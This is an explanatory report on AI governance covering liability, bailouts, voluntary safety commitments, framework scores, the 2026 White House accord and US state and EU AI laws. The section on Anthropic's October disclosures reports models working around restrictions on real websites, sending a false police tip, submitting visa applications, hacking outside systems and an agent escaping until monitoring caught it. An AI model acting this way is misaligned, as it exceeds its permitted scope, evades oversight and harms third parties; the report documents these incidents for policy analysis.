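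Two federal bills from 2025 took opposite approaches to liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish technical information about those products. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones. That bill would make it easier for the hospital patients in the Kestrel example to win. But in a $1 trillion disaster, victims who won in court could still collect only the $50 billion that the developer has.

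### Catastrophe cover is not a bailout

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman whether the government might end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not anyone has written this down. He did not expect the government to issue actual policies, and added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

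On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that government could provide a "backstop" to help finance the company's spending on computing. She soon withdrew the word. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. "Taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions," he said in the post, which is quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, speaking for the White House, ruled out any federal bailout for AI and said that if one large developer failed, others would take its place.

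The two remarks, which critics put together, concern different losses. If a developer borrows $40 billion for data centres with a government guarantee and can't repay it because too few customers buy its products, the taxpayer repays the banks, even though the developer's models have harmed nobody. Catastrophe cover pays people like the hospital patients, who never chose to take part in the business. A loan guarantee would also make it cheaper to build AI faster. It would be strange for government to fund this while developers are asking it to slow them down.

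Altman blurred the distinction when he answered Cowen's question about insurance for accidents with examples from financial crises. The two kinds of loss could also occur together. If Kestrel caused a disaster and its developer went bankrupt, thousands of businesses might still depend on the developer's other models, and officials might want to keep the company running for their sake. A law on catastrophe cover should therefore require that the money go to victims and that the developer's shareholders lose their investment first.

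Sacks's argument holds when a developer runs out of money, because its customers can move to a rival. But switching to a rival does not help people who have lost their health or homes in a disaster. A government that had refused to plan for them would have to decide during the emergency what they were owed.

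## How well have voluntary safety commitments worked?

Voluntary commitments have persuaded AI companies to publish safety policies, let outsiders test some of their models and admit to embarrassing incidents. They have worked much less well when promises were expensive to keep or outsiders could not check them. Companies can also rewrite their promises, and some have weakened them. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House outside audits and board oversight, but they face no penalty for breaking either promise.

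### What makes a company keep a promise

A company that cared only about profit would keep a voluntary commitment if

cost of keeping it < chance that a breach becomes known × loss if it does

Suppose Kestrel's developer has promised to have outsiders test every model before release. Testing its next model would delay sales and cost $300 million. If customers and staff learned that the developer had skipped the tests, it would lose $1 billion. If there is a 20% chance that they find out, the expected loss is $200 million, so the developer gains by breaking its promise. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is $500 million, so the developer does better to keep its promise. An auditor with no power to punish can therefore strengthen a promise by making a breach harder to hide.

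The most obvious consequence of breaking a voluntary safety commitment is damage to the company's reputation. But the risk of such damage gives a company little reason to keep its commitment when every rival has broken the same one, because no company then looks worse than the others.

Staff often know about a breach before anyone else, and they can object, resign or talk to a journalist. Basu cites a New York Times report from September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings did not prevent the attacks, and the public heard about the warnings only afterwards. Many employees also own shares in their company, so a delayed release costs them money.

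Customers can refuse to buy from a developer that skips its tests, and a bank or hospital may well do so. But customers mainly want to protect themselves, and few will pay more for a model because it is less likely to hurt strangers.

In the United States, breaking a public promise can be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (Wheeler, 2023) described the FTC as the enforcer of the 2023 White House commitments. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects the decision to buy. "Outside experts test every model before release" could qualify if it were false, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague. A false promise to guard a model's weights against spies might not qualify either, because few people choose a chatbot for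 that reason. When the FTC wins, a first offence usually brings only an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

The law gives companies a reason to promise less, because exact promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. A cautious company lawyer will therefore prefer vague promises.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they agreed to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. The government presented the commitments as a beginning and announced plans for an executive order and legislation (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight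 without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving points only for conduct the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero.

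A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company might guard its weights well but reveal little about how, because the details would help thieves, so the study probably understates compliance on security. But it also shows a flaw in the commitment, because the companies never agreed on a way to show that they were keeping it.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks and when they would hold back a model. This should have been one of the easiest promises to keep, because publishing a document takes little work and anyone can see if it is missing. Twelve companies published a framework, but six others that had made the promise did not, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

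### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They adapted 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the greatest risk it will accept, such as a maximum number of deaths from a biological weapon.

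Each criterion received a score from 0% to 100%, where 0% meant the company never mentioned the subject and 50% meant it had a structured approach with important gaps. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identification (finding the ways a model could do harm), analysis (setting limits on risk and measuring it), treatment (safeguards), and governance (who decides and who checks). Anthropic's total is the average of its four group scores, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

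| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
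| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are very low, partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. It is fairer to compare AI companies with what they have already shown they can promise. If one company copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75% and the median company gets 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without new research, for instance by appointing a senior risk officer or having internal auditors check safety work. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

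Other gaps are harder to close by copying another company. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none had a real process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed.

The order of the companies in the middle of the table means little. Meta's average before rounding is 21.25% and Google DeepMind's is 20.5%, so slightly different judgements on a few criteria could swap them. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, but G42 had help from people who knew what a good framework should contain.

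Their most worrying finding is how much discretion companies keep. Most use phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing drastic steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which in the game of Alder and Birch amounts to a promise to be cautious until the other company races.

### A weak document or weak practice

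Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document says it will. Suppose one company, Alder, promises that it "will" delay any model that outsiders can turn into a hacking tool, then releases one anyway. Another, Birch, promises only that it "may consider" a delay, but it delays a release by six weeks when testers find a similar problem. Alder would get the higher score even though Birch protected the public better.

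xAI is a real example of poor follow-through. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The draft framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. There may have been a good reason to remove them. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies do not explain their revisions, outsiders have trouble telling a sensible correction from a retreat.

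Anthropic has since weakened its commitments as well. In February 2026 it replaced the May 2025 framework that had earned the highest score, dropping its promise to slow or stop development on its own. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Reputation, staff and customers all gave Anthropic reasons to keep the promise, but competition outweighed them. Consumer-protection law probably didn't prevent the change, since a company that openly changes a policy has not deceived anyone about it.

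A weak written commitment is a problem even when the company's practice is good. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can hardly ever break its promise, so it might do well in a study of whether companies keep their promises while telling the public almost nothing about what it will do. Birch's managers could also stop being careful next year without contradicting anything they had published.

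### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. All six companies had published frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, as had Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, which did not sign.

The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Most of its text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits, with large gaps in all of them:

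| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | How well the controls must work |
| Internal team | To check the controls and make sure problems get fixed | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have someone independent assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, who pays and who sees the results |
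| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | What happens if they do not |

The layers would fill some gaps, particularly for the companies whose frameworks had no role for internal auditors. But under the accord, auditors would assess whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If Kestrel's developer designs a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with attacks, and it stops 60%, the auditor can truthfully report that the filter works. This is why Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

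The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it names none. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord, and her article is headlined "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is still a good one because a company could satisfy the accord by hiring a firm with no experience of frontier models.

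Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that the signatories have given their word and nobody can sue them under the accord for breaking it. He also compared it to a constitution, according to Basu. Unlike most constitutions, the accord has no court that can overrule those it binds. It also has no inspectors or fines, and it gives no one outside a company the power to stop a release. According to its text, though, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

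### What the signatories have done since

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in October that the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman would lead the force. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

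| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Setting dates is an improvement, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The order is odd, though, because the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so at first there may be little to audit against. The board committee could also meet before any audit is complete, since, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to hold that meeting is worded more weakly than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes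 the White House's statement that the companies "will aim to" hold it, so a company that tried and failed would still have met the commitment.

It is too early to know whether the signatories will comply. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models, which might count as an outside evaluation, although it did so as part of its own plan for embedded evaluators. The deadlines suggest that, two months after signing, at least some companies had not finished setting up the teams and audits they had promised.

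### What Anthropic's October disclosures revealed and missed

The accord contains no promise to tell the public or the government about incidents, but Anthropic did so ten days after signing. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

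In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In another case, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model in testing had submitted visa applications. That incident prompted the task force's first action. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

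These cases show why self-reporting is valuable. The tip was marked as spam, so the police might never have learned that an AI model sent it. Only the developer had the records connecting the model to the website.

The delay shows how much incident reporting depends on the developer's own monitoring. A promise to report incidents promptly doesn't help until the company notices them. Much faster detection is possible, since OpenAI's monitoring system took 15 minutes to raise an alarm when an agent escaped in September. Once a company knows about an incident, it can still take weeks to decide whether to tell anyone, and a deadline would help with that.

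Companies also judge how serious their own incidents are. A company may be fair in calling one false tip among thousands "minimal", but a detective who had spent a week on it would disagree. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could check that judgement and look for incidents the company had missed.

Self-reporting can mislead people about which company is safest. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have 20 incidents. Alder searches all its records, finds 12 incidents and publishes them. Birch searches a few of its records and publishes two incidents. Birch appears six times safer because it searched less, and Alder's managers learn that publishing incidents brings bad press. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore poor evidence that its models behave worse than those of companies that have disclosed less.

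### The case for acting before there is a law

Companies can agree on a promise much faster than Congress can pass a law. In a recent British example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, about two months after negotiations began with a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). But promises made quickly can be too vague to check. The ten principles commit the companies to "a human-centred approach", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had broken that commitment.

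Self-regulation also faces less political opposition. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, written after the fight over California's SB 1047, judged a similar federal law impossible and self-regulation potentially acceptable. This is a good argument for accepting self-regulation for now, but it has been weaker since the summer of 2026, when some of the largest developers began asking for binding rules.

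Companies can also correct a bad voluntary rule more easily than Congress can amend a law, which Amodei gave as a reason for his earlier caution about legislating. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* says private companies have the technical knowledge and agility that oversight needs. It also describes a democratic gap, in which companies that regulate themselves choose which risks everyone else has to accept.

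The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that they let people test a rule before making it compulsory. Lawmakers can treat the twelve frameworks as draft rules and see which provisions at least one company was willing to accept. Some of these commitments have since become law. But to learn from these tests, lawmakers would need records, which the frameworks alone don't provide, of how often companies held back a model because of a threshold, what the delay cost and whether the safeguards worked.

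### The case for binding rules

On 16 September 2026, two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The letter, which ARI (2026), or Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed and published, acknowledges that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency. The signatories argue that this progress will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They ask Congress for three things:

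- Government, not the companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models and how companies develop them, including before companies use the models internally.
- Federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed.

The accord meets none of these demands in full. It includes independent audits, but the companies agreed to them voluntarily and set the standards themselves.

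The letter's signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, so the demand for binding rules extends beyond AI safety groups. The letter is less useful as evidence of how often commitments fail. It mentions the summer's incidents and whistleblowers but doesn't count broken promises, and its claim that AI companies have broken the public's trust "time and again" is broader than its examples.

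Commentators at Brookings, a Washington think tank, have made a similar case for years. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warned in 2024 that without enforceable, uniform standards, some companies would cut corners and leave society to deal with the consequences. Anthropic's 2026 policy change fits that warning, although Anthropic says it was responding to competitors, not trying to get ahead of them. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) add that many Americans do not trust AI and that only Congress can restore their trust. That last claim seems too strong, since a badly enforced law could disappoint people as much as a broken promise.

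A law would give companies more reason to keep their promises. It would also bind companies that never made any, such as the six that left their frameworks unpublished, if they do business in the country concerned. A law alone would not have helped anyone find the false tip sooner. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, whether reporting is voluntary or required, so lawmakers would also have to require monitoring and let someone inspect it.

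Voluntary and binding rules can also work together. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Thomas would let the industry write its own binding rules under government supervision, as American finance has long done. Under such a scheme, Anthropic could not have dropped its promise just because a rival was moving faster, and the same rule would have bound the rival.

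## How have the companies' positions shaped AI law?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI since 2025. These laws mostly require what the largest developers had already promised to do, and none lets a state stop a release. Lawmakers dropped several duties that companies and their trade groups had opposed, so the companies and trade groups probably had some influence. But the governors had their own reasons to want lighter rules, and Illinois adopted a yearly outside audit over the trade groups' objections. No comparable federal law exists, and the companies disagree about whether one should override state laws.

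### Ways to influence a law

A developer can influence a law years before anyone drafts it by writing a policy that legislators later copy. Several companies had published safety frameworks before Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 53, his 2025 bill on frontier AI. His office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", so the companies had chosen its starting point.

A company can support or oppose a bill openly or through a trade association, and a company that belongs to several associations can be on both sides of the same bill. Gizmodo reported that trade associations whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed SB 53. After the governor signed it, a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

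Companies can also back a weaker alternative, as OpenAI did with the Illinois liability shield, SB 3444. They can refuse when a government asks them to sign a code. And they can spend money on lobbyists and elections, hoping that more sympathetic lawmakers will write the next bill.

### California's veto and second attempt

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, was much stricter than anything a state has since enacted. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the earlier bill's requirements. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an outside auditor to check their compliance. Data centres would have had to find out whether customers were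 training large models.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

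A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the objection in his SB 1047 veto message applies to SB 53 at least as well. The main difference is that SB 53 has no ban on dangerous releases, no shutdown requirement and no audit. His change of mind can reasonably be defended, because a disclosure rule aimed at the wrong models does less damage than a ban on them, and by 2025 he had a report from an expert group he had appointed. Still, the objection in his message cannot fully explain the veto.

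SB 53 also shrank on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
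- They took whistleblower protection away from contractors.
- They made some kinds of incident reportable only if actual harm results.

The loss of the audit is telling because the governor's own experts had favoured outside assessment. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that lawmakers added third-party assessments to follow the experts' recommendations.

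The change to incident reports looks worse after the events of 2026. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or some larger catastrophe. If spies stole Kestrel's weights in March and first hurt someone with them in December, the developer would not have to report the theft until December. The same condition applies to loss of control. SB 53 therefore shares the gap in Anthropic's June framework and may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

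Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. It also wanted more detailed disclosure of tests, and regulators with the power to update the rules. Regulators did not get that power, because lawmakers had removed the attorney general's authority to adjust which developers the law covers and required a yearly report of recommendations instead.

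### New York starts with a stricter bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress fought it, as did a lobbying network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

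A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul sent the bill back with the original text crossed out and replaced with language nearly identical to SB 53. Her version therefore closely followed a law that another state had already weakened.

New York legislators won back some concessions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. They would also have to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power its California counterpart lacks.

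The final law does not include the ban on unsafe releases. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the text Hochul signed in March 2026 has no audit requirement and sets fines at a tenth of the original amount.

One of the changes mainly helps newcomers and their investors rather than large companies. The original bill covered developers according to what they spent on computing, but the final law puts its main duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train a frontier model and be exempt from most of the law, while OpenAI and Google have to comply under either test. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community", meaning venture capitalists.

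### Illinois keeps the audit

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which uses the same definitions as the other two laws and adds a yearly audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the senate passed it, requires the auditor to have experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any important departure from the law's requirements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

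TechNet, NetChoice and other trade groups objected that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit only checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The second reply is less reassuring, because a developer with a vague framework can easily pass such an audit. The audits in the White House accord have the same weakness.

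OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has often clashed with OpenAI, had expected the company to push for a bill that copied the California and New York laws and required no audit. He said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that he was pleasantly surprised. OpenAI's endorsement is good evidence that it was willing to accept legally required outside audits, but weaker evidence that it would accept an auditor who could judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

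### Europe's code and Meta's refusal

The EU AI Act puts legal duties on every developer that offers general-purpose models in Europe. By default, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

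The Act states these duties broadly, so independent experts drafted a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

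Refusing to sign the optional code gave Meta limited freedom, because it still has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. If enough companies had refused, they could have influenced the rules, because the Commission would have had to decide case by case what counts as compliance. But most of the leading developers signed, so Meta had little leverage.

The code is stricter than the American laws on some points. Under the code, developers should have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They should also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

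| | Strictest demands | Developers and industry groups | What happened to those demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Ban on unsafe releases; shutdown ability; audits | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic and Musk cautiously for | The governor rejected them all | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Audits; $10 million fines | Anthropic for; trade groups against | Lawmakers dropped the audits and cut the fines | In force since January 2026 |
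| RAISE Act, New York | Ban on unsafe releases; fines of up to $30 million | Anthropic for; trade groups and venture capitalists against | The governor's rewrite removed the ban and cut the fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly audits | Anthropic and OpenAI for; trade groups against | The audits survived | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation; fast incident reports | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed in part; Meta refused | Both survived, with exceptions | Optional, but the Act's duties are binding |

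### Do the laws stop at what developers already do?

The core of the state laws changes little for the most careful developers, who were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. The same rules go beyond what other companies were already doing. xAI, for example, had released Grok 4 without a model card two months before SB 53 became law.

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for misleading the public about whether it does. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could push companies to "dial back" their safety programmes. But SB 53 does much more to keep frameworks public than to keep them strong, because a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

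Some duties go beyond usual practice. Developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They must also give staff an anonymous way to raise safety concerns. In New York, a large developer cannot operate a frontier model without filing an ownership statement and helping to fund the regulator. The Illinois audit requirement also goes beyond usual practice, since most of the frameworks SaferAI scored did not mention even an internal audit.

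Lawmakers removed or avoided everything that would have let a state overrule a developer, and they set low fines. Suppose Kestrel cost $500 million in computing to train, its developer earns $27 billion a year, and the developer breaks each law.

| Law | Largest fine, first violation | Largest fine, later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed), if the model caused harm or an imminent threat | $50 million | $150 million |
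| RAISE Act as first signed | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | $810 million | $810 million |

The SB 1047 figures are 10% and 30% of the cost of computing, and the European figure is 3% of worldwide revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 20 minutes. A state could fine a company for several violations at once, and victims can still sue under ordinary tort law. But a company that obeys these state laws probably does so more for its reputation, or because it agrees with them, than from fear of the fine.

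### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without passing federal rules to replace them. The House of Representatives approved this moratorium as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A later attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed. NOTUS attributes the two failures to bipartisan opposition.

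President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A president can tell federal lawyers to challenge a state law but cannot repeal it. Cooley advised companies in March that the California and New York laws would stand until Congress or the courts acted. By then the White House was urging Congress to override those laws.

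In early 2025, OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield AI companies from state rules on frontier models if they voluntarily let the federal AI safety institute, now CAISI, examine their models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". This arrangement could have replaced a compulsory state duty with voluntary federal testing.

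When Congress did not act, Lehane turned to what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. He told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says each state should adopt a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. He warns against "policy creep" beyond these three elements and wants to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

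Lehane's list is stronger than California's law because it includes audits. States that only copy one another can't improve on the first law, but Illinois copied California's definitions and still added an audit. David Dayen of The American Prospect accused the industry of playing a "federal-state game", seeking federal obstacles to state laws while weakening the laws themselves. He suggested that Hochul's rewrite might make federal preemption unnecessary.

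Anthropic argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in the words of Amodei's November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz. The distinction matters only where a state wants stricter rules than Congress sets. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days but did not require audits, a floor would let Illinois keep its 72-hour deadline and its audits. Under a ceiling, Illinois would lose both, and people there would have less protection than before Congress acted.

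Amodei publicly fought the 2025 moratorium, so this view is not new. However, Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic would accept preemption by a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal, and the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would have displaced much of state law. They find no explicit position on preemption from Google.

SB 315 makes a sensible compromise by letting a developer follow a federal standard in place of the Illinois rules if the state finds that standard at least as strict, including on audits. This gives companies a single set of rules without letting a weak federal law reduce protection. The compromise would work less well if many states made their own demands, because each would have to judge the federal standard separately.

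In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a draft federal framework. Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions worth supporting. His support for a federal framework suggests that OpenAI saw reverse federalism as a way to get a national standard while Congress was stuck, and that it still prefers that Congress set the standard.

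### AI money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate. The AI industry's largest is Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the spending, lists $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI itself was endorsing audits in Illinois at about the time Brockman's money was helping to fund attacks on the author of New York's AI law.

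On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and is tied to three super PACs. The same tracker lists another $30 million from donors the group has not named, even though it campaigns for openness.

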